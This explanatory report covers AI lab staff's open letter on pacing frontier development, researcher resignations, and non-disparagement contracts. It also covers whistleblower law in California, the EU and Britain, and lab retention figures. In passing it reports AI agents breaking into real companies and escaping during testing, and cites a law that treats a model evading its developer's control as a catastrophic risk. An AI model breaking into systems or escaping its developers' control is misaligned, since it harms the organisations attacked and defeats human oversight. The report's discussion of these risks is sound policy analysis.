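| Employer | Names among the first twenty | Most senior |
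|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Dario Amodei, chief executive, and four other co-founders |
| OpenAI and its foundation | 4 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google, including DeepMind | 4 | Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer |
| Meta | 3 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |
| Thinking Machines | 1 | John Schulman, chief scientist |

The organisers seem to have chosen these names for prominence, so they are a poor guide to how the other signatures divide between companies. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reports that Microsoft employees also signed. Two of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 are on the list, Schulman in the table and Leike among the Anthropic names.

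OpenAI supported the letter as a company. It said in a statement that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Mowshowitz reproduces the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

### Why staff asked the government

The opponents of Project Maven had petitioned their chief executive because he could cancel the contract. "Pacing the Frontier" argues that no single company can solve the problem it raises, because each company and each country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself.

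This is the prisoner's dilemma mentioned in the Axios headline. Suppose two labs can each race or slow down, and both would rather slow down together than race each other. Racing gives a lab a lead if its rival slows down and keeps it from falling behind if its rival races, so both race and end up with the outcome they like less. An agreement could change this, but only if each lab can check that the other is keeping to it and can speed up again if it isn't. The "technical" tools in the letter would presumably do the checking. Bringing in other countries, above all China, would require governments.

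Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Schulman hoped the labs would voluntarily begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. These positions are compatible, since companies could prepare for an agreement before being bound by one. But some of the signatories ran the companies and didn't need the US government's permission to start designing the mechanisms.

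Signing the letter was also much safer for employees than signing the Maven petition or the letters against Nimbus, because few would expect their employer to punish them for signing something that its chief executive or chief scientist had also signed. The letter put little pressure on those executives, who could endorse all of it without having to change what they were doing.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

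Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, after the company had dropped its pledge to pause. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, while Leike and Kokotajlo had worked on safety and governance.

Huxiu reports that Coxon decided to leave after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the next year. Some of those involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time, and had even less hope of international cooperation. Coxon had assumed that society would take superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seriously once it was near. His work had at first felt like any other mathematical research, but by the end he thought he might be truly frightened of the next model the company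 trained, or the one after that.

Coxon resigned on the evening of 8 September, US time, and explained why in a statement on X. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the statement. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of his two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but had accepted a race with their rivals. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

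He thought that agreements between American labs had become more likely since the Hugging Face attack, but that preventing a race between countries might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep working because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. He had no new job to announce. In the later interview he said his plan was to not take part, resign and tell people roughly why, and that he had no idea what came after that.

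Neither company had replied to NPR's questions by the next day (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*). Two senior Anthropic researchers did respond, in a personal capacity, and largely agreed with the researcher who had resigned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

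Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, whereas Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", about four years away. Hubinger's figure was fairly close to earlier opinion in the field. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.

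Coxon's resignation probably attracted so much attention partly because people who were staying publicly agreed with him. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk and put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Fortune (2026) judged that neither his departure nor Sutskever's had quite the same effect. The timing also mattered, because agents had already broken into real companies when Coxon wrote, and readers could connect his warning to those break-ins.

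Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, told Fortune that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he had revealed nothing new about either company's practices. Another critic expected such general warnings to frighten people and lead to "terrible policy". Krietzberg is right that Coxon described what his colleagues believe and gave no evidence of hidden wrongdoing. But Coxon was objecting to what the companies do openly, so his objection did not depend on exposing a secret.

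### David Robinson and other departures

Joe Benton and Josh Engels, who also left their labs in September, went to METR to test models from outside. Their choice suggests that they expected independent testing to help, whereas Coxon left without knowing what would be useful.

Jeffrey Wu, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York Magazine that the two companies justify themselves in opposite ways. As Huxiu recounts it, OpenAI stresses the benefits of AI and so has to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stresses the risks and needs its competitors to look dangerous so that racing them seems right. Wu's account helps explain why an employee can change companies and feel the same distress.

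David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October after three and a half years. He had led its safety team's transparency work and the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Huxiu reports that he also led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. The safety reports publicly described how OpenAI followed that policy.

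In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that the problem was OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. The company releases a product, looks for faults and then improves its safeguards, which it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

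OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The first three measures are useful, but adding them after a breach still follows the method Robinson criticised. The last would address his criticism if OpenAI kept to it. In the week he left, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's safety tests, which was some evidence that it might keep to this commitment.

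Iterative deployment also has a reasonable defence, which is that engineers cannot foresee every fault in a new kind of system, and releasing modest versions early lets them find problems while the damage is small. Robinson in effect replies that the damage is no longer small. The Hugging Face attack supports him, particularly because the agents escaped during testing, before any public release.

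Some of the people New York Magazine interviewed were driven by concerns other than catastrophe. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was concerned about what AI would do to people's jobs. She thought the debate over safety had concentrated on the extremes of present-day bias and human extinction, and had neglected the economic upheaval in between. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, founded an organisation called AVERI to audit AI companies because he did not want them to assess themselves.

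### Support from the heads of the companies

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei presented a plan for developing AI more cautiously. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed it. At the end of the month, AI executives met President Trump and signed a promise to adopt more safety measures. The promise was not binding and looked hastily written, according to Сизов (2026), in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*.

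Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposed legislation that would require frontier labs to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept independent evaluators on their premises. The government could block training it considered too risky. A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. This waiting period directly addresses the automated research that had worried the signatories in July. Amodei still opposed a general pause, so he did not propose the temporary ban that Coxon thought might be necessary.

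Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Sacks had long doubted Anthropic's motives. According to The Daily Wire, he had dismissed its safety warnings as a "sales pitch", and in September he wanted its share sale halted until someone had investigated the "whistleblower" claims.

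The charge of regulatory capture is plausible for risk assessments and outside testing, which Anthropic can afford more easily than a start-up can. It is less persuasive for the waiting period and the government's power to block training, because these would hold back the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. On the charge that the warnings are a sales pitch, Coxon wrote that executives tone down their fears for the press and say more in private. If he is right, the warnings are unlikely to be mere advertising, though sincere warnings could still help the company's reputation.

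### What the letter may have caused

The heads of the companies adopted the July letter's cause and language within seven weeks, but this does not show that the letter persuaded them. Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism in June, and Amodei signed the letter himself, so it did not change his mind. Coxon's post and the public alarm that followed came much closer to the September announcements. According to Сизов, Coxon's comments led to the wider debate in which Amodei presented his plan.

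Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the concerns in the letter. But they were also investigating what their agents had done, and the break-ins alone would have been reason enough to pause. The pauses also complicate the case for asking the government, because they show that a company can slow down without an agreement, at least briefly, after an embarrassing accident. They did not last long or cover everything, since OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

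The letter's most likely effect is the one Schulman hoped for when he wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge". Many senior people already thought the industry might have to slow down, but each had reason to fear looking weak by saying so alone. After July, Altman knew that his own chief scientist and a rival's chief executive had signed the same sentence, which may have made it easier for him to support Amodei in September. No published account of his decision confirms this.

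The signatories made their request to the US government, and its result is harder to judge. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This is the closest step so far to the international effort described in the letter. Huo had reported earlier that researchers were placing much of their hope in those talks. Both governments had their own reasons to hold them, and a dialogue is still a long way from tools that could verify a slowdown.

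### Staff who see the risk differently

Hubinger and Marks agreed with much of what Coxon wrote and kept their jobs. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes two groups inside every AI company. People in the first would rather be doing anything else but believe that AI will kill people without their help. People in the second love the work and expect AI to save people. Someone in the first group can feel severe moral distress and still think resigning would be wrong, because a less worried person would take the job.

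Kokotajlo calls the reasoning behind this position "moral debt". He had often heard people at the labs say they must first gain power and credibility, and would then use them for good, for example by supporting better regulation. They gain power by advancing the technology they fear, and as long as a rival is close behind, they can keep putting off the good they intend to do. This is a serious objection to a company's strategy, but it applies less to a researcher such as Hubinger, whose alignment work, if it is useful at all, is useful now.

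The second group has said less in public about Coxon, who thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. Some of them might answer that they have considered the stakes and reached a different conclusion. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at following their users' intentions most of the time. Nolan notes that the consequences can be worse when they fail to do so. An employee who accepts the executives' argument can see work on a stronger model as a contribution to safety.

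Others express what Jameton called moral uncertainty rather than moral distress. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and that he didn't know (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026).

The firmest public sceptics work outside the labs. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because he thinks their abilities are more uneven and limited than the companies' press releases suggest, but he says they could still do a great deal of harm. Models' mathematical breakthroughs in 2026 count against his claim that their abilities are limited, though skill at mathematics does not show that a system would seize power. Security experts who spoke to Hall for *AI insiders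 fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* saw the agents' break-ins as a reason for tighter oversight rather than panic.

Natasha Lennard, a columnist at The Intercept, made a political objection in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), arguing that talk of extinction lets executives avoid the harms AI already does, including its use in war and the effects of data centres. Staff who oppose military contracts may well share her irritation when a company that sells to the Pentagon warns of the end of humanity. But an employee can hold both concerns, as Turner did.

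## Contracts and laws that govern speaking out

David Robinson and Jacob Coxon criticised OpenAI publicly soon after leaving a lab. Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who criticised the company risked losing vested equity worth perhaps millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped those terms after a journalist exposed them, but in late 2026 some British staff at Google DeepMind still had contracts that banned criticism for life. Laws in California, the European Union and Britain override such terms for certain reports of danger or wrongdoing, but these laws seldom help someone who objects to a legal contract their employer has signed.

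### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that OpenAI gave departing staff an exit agreement forbidding them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it. Staff who leave a lab normally forfeit only their unvested equity, but anyone who refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, or who signed and later broke its terms, could lose all their vested equity as well.

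OpenAI paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. The governing documents let the company cancel the units of anyone who did not sign a general release within 60 days of leaving, and the release led to the ban on criticism. Documents that Piper published in Vox a few days later showed that OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales at which staff turned their units into cash, so a critic might keep the units but never be able to sell them. An employee who left with $750,000 in vested equity would have had to stay silent to be sure of getting any of it.

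The secrecy made the terms hard to discover, because former employees who had signed could not warn current staff. Daniel Kokotajlo could talk about the terms because he had refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then reported that his signature was on the 2023 company papers that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without noticing the clause, but other executives had signed exit letters that spelled out the threat. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, except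 where the company had also promised not to criticize them.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to the authorities. They said the agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal officials. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

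### The lifelong clause at DeepMind

When Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, she made public the employment agreement it gives researchers. According to Steinhorn, it bars employees for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. Staff accepted this ban when they took the job, whereas OpenAI had presented its ban to staff when they left. No report links the DeepMind clause to equity, so the likely penalties were dismissal and a lawsuit.

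Two DeepMind researchers resigned that month over military work, which led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Citing a Washington Post report, Wilkins (2026) writes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

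Google responded in early November. According to Breese, an executive told British staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson said it had changed the contracts of new hires. The position then differed by group:

| Group | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New hires | The contract no longer bans criticism after they leave |
| Former staff | The clause is still in their contracts, but Google says it does not enforce it |
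| Current staff on older contracts | The clause is still there, and Steinhorn reports that the company is "looking to" amend it |

Google has not said how many people have the older contracts. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that new hires' contracts no longer extend the ban on criticising the company beyond employment, which suggests that the ban still applies while they work there.

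Staff want the clause removed from existing contracts because an executive's assurance is weaker than an amendment. An English court might hold Google to the assurance if a former employee had relied on it, but Google could probably withdraw it for the future by giving notice. Anyone deciding whether to talk to a reporter would have to consider the risk of arguing this in court against one of the richest companies in the world. One employee said that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

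Google's spokesperson said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google's conduct gives this some support, since Neel Nanda and Andreas Kirsch both spoke out publicly while working at DeepMind and the company is not known to have sued either. But Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) reproduces a post Kirsch wrote the day after Liguori resigned, in which he said staff were scared to speak about safety and warfare because of their contracts. Well-known researchers may have been more willing to risk speaking out.

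Companies have a legitimate reason to limit what staff disclose, because researchers know trade secrets, customers' business and colleagues' private affairs. A confidentiality clause already covers most of that. Adding a lifelong ban on negative opinions mainly protects the company from embarrassment. Liguori responded to the ban by saying that "criticism is not disparagement".

### The "Right to Warn" letter

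On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at DeepMind, including Nanda. Six withheld their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal activity, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They asked companies to commit to four principles:

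1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate by withholding vested pay.
2. It will set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with its board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, provided that staff protect trade secrets.
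4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee who judges the internal process a failure release company documents. A mistaken employee could expose security weaknesses or help a rival. The signatories tried to limit this risk by saying that staff should avoid disclosing confidential material unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists.

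OpenAI has partly met the first two principles. It withdrew its exit terms, opened an anonymous hotline and published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them. In its safety policy later that year, it promised that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that the clause existed.

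Unless a company publishes its whole whistleblowing policy, employees cannot check, before reporting anything, who will read the report and what counts as retaliation. In its summer 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its whole policy. DeepMind's British contracts fell short of the letter's first principle for more than two years after two of its people had signed it. No frontier lab appears to have adopted the fourth principle.

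### California's SB 53

California turned part of the second principle into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

The act protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. Jan Leike's former job at OpenAI would almost certainly qualify. Coxon's work on pretraining might not, although he worked more closely than most people with the capabilities that frightened him. The definition does not include contractors.

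A protected report must concern either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. For this purpose, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

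- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A fault likely to kill 40 people would therefore not meet the threshold. The act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so an employee who fears what the Pentagon will lawfully do with a model cannot rely on this part of the act.

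Employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the list does not include the press. The larger developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and pass reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. In court, if the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

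An older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects staff outside safety roles. It covers any employee who tells a government agency or a manager about what they reasonably believe is a breach of law. SB 53 makes this protection more useful because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer on any team who thinks the company has lied about such a risk can now point to a law it may have broken.

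### The European Union and Britain

The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They can report to an authority without telling their employer first. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. A contract cannot remove a worker's rights under the directive. If a worker shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected.

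The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. Usually, the worker must first have reported to an authority that then failed to take appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go to the press sooner if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authority would do nothing or expose them to retaliation.

These protections do little for staff who report concerns about weapons, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Some national laws are broader than the directive. France, for example, protects people who report a threat to the public interest even if nobody has broken a law, but not if they reveal defence secrets.

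In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not be illegal, so British law can in principle cover some risks that the "Right to Warn" signatories thought whistleblower laws did not cover. Workers are protected from their first day in a job, and they remain protected after they leave. A contract term is void so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure, so DeepMind's clause could not lawfully have prevented one.

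The worker has to disclose facts, however. Liguori told Ette Media that an outside consultancy had warned Google that its Israeli contract could facilitate human rights violations, which is information a tribunal could examine. She also said that "basically no good can be done there", an opinion that British whistleblowing law would not protect by itself.

Disclosures to the employer are the easiest to protect, while those to the press must meet further conditions. The worker must believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must normally have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Going to the press must also be reasonable in the circumstances. Liguori had raised Nimbus inside the company many times, which would help her meet the condition on raising the matter first, but she would still have to show that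 what she disclosed fell into one of the legal categories.

### Collective action and federal law in the United States

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, with or without a union. A petition can qualify, but its subject has to be connected to the workers' interests as employees. The labour board attorney who approved Microsoft's dismissals over a Gaza protest found too little connection. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1953, when it upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute at the time, but the leaflets did not mention it.

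This act does not protect supervisors. A supervisor is someone with the authority to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other staff, or effectively to recommend such steps, using independent judgement. Courts also exclude managers who shape company policy. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed the April 2026 letter asking Google to refuse classified work. Signatures from such senior staff worry executives most, but most of these signatories probably fell into one of the excluded groups, so Google could dismiss them for signing more easily than it could dismiss other staff.

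The rule exists because employers need some people who will side with the company in a dispute with staff. It is an awkward fit for frontier labs because a senior researcher who leads a small team may have little influence over which customers the company accepts.

A federal statute also protects employees of defence contractors who report a breach of law related to a defence contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers reports to a member of Congress, an inspector general, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, but not to a newspaper. It is less certain that the statute covers "Other Transaction" agreements, the form many of the Pentagon's AI deals reportedly take.

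Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and two House members introduced a companion bill. It would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let foreigners steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, it would not limit protection to staff in safety roles or require a danger to more than 50 people. Employers could not use contracts or private arbitration to remove these rights.

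Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill by early December 2026. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How the rules would apply to one engineer

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier lab learns that colleagues published a safety report that left out a test in which a model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon. The engineer also objects to the lab's contract to supply the Pentagon with a model for choosing targets, though the contract is legal. The protection available depends on which concern the engineer acts on, how, and where.

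| Action | In San Francisco | In London |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the hidden result to an authority | Strong | Strong, if the authority is one the law names for that subject |
| Criticises the weapons contract in the press | Weak | Weak |
| Circulates a petition against the contract | Depends on its demands and the engineer's rank | Stronger if it is union activity |
| Refuses to work on the contract | Weak, unless the task is illegal or conflicts with a protected belief | Somewhat better |
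| Criticises the company after leaving | Depends on what the engineer signed | Depends on what the engineer signed |

The hidden test result is the clearest case. In San Francisco, a safety engineer could report it under SB 53, and an engineer on another team could report a misleading statement under section 1102.5. In an EU office, the omission might breach the AI Act's testing and reporting duties for the most capable models. An engineer who gave the result to a journalist first would lose the Californian protections, and the British and European ones would apply only if the conditions for going public were met.

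An engineer who criticizes the weapons contract is not reporting wrongdoing. In San Francisco, the First Amendment would not protect the engineer, because it restrains the government, not private employers. California forbids employers to control their staff's political activities, and the engineer could argue that opposing military AI is political. The company would answer that it dismissed the engineer for attacking its business, and it might well win. In London, the engineer could claim that the contract endangers lives, but would need specific facts about how the military uses the model. An engineer without a security clearance is unlikely to have those facts, and one with a clearance could commit a crime by revealing them.

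Whether US labour law covers the petition could depend on its wording. A petition for a right to refuse military work has a much better chance than one asking the lab to drop the Pentagon as a customer, because it concerns what the company can order its staff to do rather than which customers it chooses. If the engineer leads a team and assigns its work, the law may not protect them with either wording. In London, the law protects union members who take part in the union's activities at an appropriate time, even if the employer does not recognise the union.

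Refusing the task is riskier. California law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but this contract is legal, and employers can fire most American employees for any reason the law does not forbid. The engineer might have a stronger claim by objecting on grounds of conscience. US discrimination law covers moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones, but not political opinions. Employers must accommodate the beliefs it covers unless doing so would impose a substantial burden. British law protects philosophical beliefs, and British judges have given pacifism as an example.

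A pacifist such as René Mayrhofer might therefore have had a stronger claim than Alex Turner, because a court would see an objection to all war as a belief system but may see an objection to one contract's wording as a business disagreement. General unfair dismissal law would also cover the London engineer after two years in the job, a period that falls to six months in January 2027, but a tribunal might find it fair to dismiss someone who refused a reasonable instruction.

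Once the engineer has left, the company can no longer threaten dismissal. Without a non-disparagement clause, the engineer could say almost anything that was true and not confidential. Under OpenAI's old exit agreement, the engineer could have lost all their vested equity for the same remarks. Under DeepMind's older contract, the engineer would have to trust Google's assurance. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2023 that employers may not even offer ordinary staff severance terms that broadly ban criticism, but the ruling does not cover supervisors and a later board can reverse it.

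### Why lawful conduct gets the least protection

Most of these laws protect people who help the authorities discover something, such as an engineer who reports a concealed test and so gives a regulator new evidence it can act on. An engineer who says that a published weapons contract is immoral gives the regulator nothing to investigate. If that engineer were fired for saying so, a court would have to judge the contract itself to decide whether the dismissal was unjust, and judges usually leave such questions to companies and elected governments.

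Employers and other staff have an interest in this limit. If the law protected every sincere moral objection, a company could find it hard to rely on staff to carry out controversial decisions. Engineers who think democracies need military AI could see colleagues obstruct work they consider a duty. But these engineers could also use that protection to attack an employer that refused defence contracts.

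The limit is harder to defend where legislators have not yet decided what the law should be, as with the new forms of AI surveillance that Anthropic raised with the Pentagon. An employee who sees such a use before legislators do has information they need, but may have no breach of law to report. Britain's danger category and the federal bill would each cover part of this gap, but only for people who can describe a specific danger. Someone who objects that the work is wrong would still depend on the employer's tolerance or a contractual right to refuse.

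## What is known about morale and retention

The law leaves most moral objectors dependent on their employer's tolerance, and an employer has more reason to be tolerant if objectors might leave. Two outside firms have estimated how well each lab retains its staff. Their estimates vary widely between labs but don't show why people left. Surveys and research on other kinds of work offer some evidence about the reasons.

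### Anthropic's workforce

Anthropic published some staffing costs on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of the year. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the cost at more than $100,000 per person per month. Personnel costs usually include benefits, taxes and shares as well as salary, so few staff can be taking home that much in cash.

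These sums allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's headcount. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts revenue at $6.6 million per employee. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, which implies about 5,000 people. The true number is probably a little higher, because Fried's figure uses twelve months of revenue. Dividing the personnel bill by $100,000 a month gives about 5,250.

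The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated from Anthropic's age and growth that its median employee had been there for about nine months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026). Anthropic has not confirmed the figure. If it is right, about half the staff joined after mid-February 2026, around the time Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and refused the Pentagon's terms. Many of them could have known about both decisions when they took the job, so the dropped pledge would feel like a betrayal mainly to the longer-serving half. Recent hires can still object. Jacob Coxon, for example, joined in May and resigned in September.

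Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a class of shares for staff other than the co-founders. These shares carry no right to profits and let holders vote "only on certain limited matters". The co-founders' share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, so the staff shares are unlikely to decide a dispute over a contract.

### Retention at the main labs

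Attrition is the share of a workforce that leaves in a given period. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured retention, the share of employees still at a company two years after it hired them. Zeki Data, a British company that sells data on technical staff, counted how many people each lab hired for every one who left. Nolan (2026) published Zeki's results in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

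| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Yearly attrition this implies | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | about 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 12% | roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | about 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | about 20% | 3 in 2025 |

The third column assumes that each company lost the same proportion of the group in both years.

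Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject. SignalFire invests in start-ups, so it benefits if engineers think start-ups are good places to work. Zeki sells data about the market and benefits when a dramatic shift in it gets publicity. These interests do not make the numbers wrong, but outsiders cannot check the numbers against the labs' own records, and DeepMind did not comment on Zeki's findings.

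SignalFire's figures are also old. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says the Anthropic group was hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was a small fraction of its present size. The two years over which their retention was measured ended before any of the disputes of 2026. Fortune (2025) described the group as everyone hired "over the last two years", which would include people who had hardly had time to leave. SignalFire's own definition is stricter and more useful.

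Zeki's ratio is easy to misread as a measure of how unhappy people are. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100. If one hires 200 people and the other hires 2,200, their ratios are 2 to 1 and 22 to 1, although exactly the same number of people left. Much of Anthropic's lead therefore comes from how fast it is growing. Zeki put the growth of its research and engineering staff at 152 per cent a year since 2022, against 97 per cent at OpenAI and 27 per cent at DeepMind. (A workforce growing at 152 per cent a year doubles in about nine months, which supports Kedrosky's estimate.)

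If both companies grew in 2025 at their average rates, their ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. This rough estimate removes the effect of growth from the comparison and is consistent with SignalFire's finding that OpenAI loses people at a higher rate. DeepMind's ratio comes from a single quarter, so a similar estimate for it would be unreliable.

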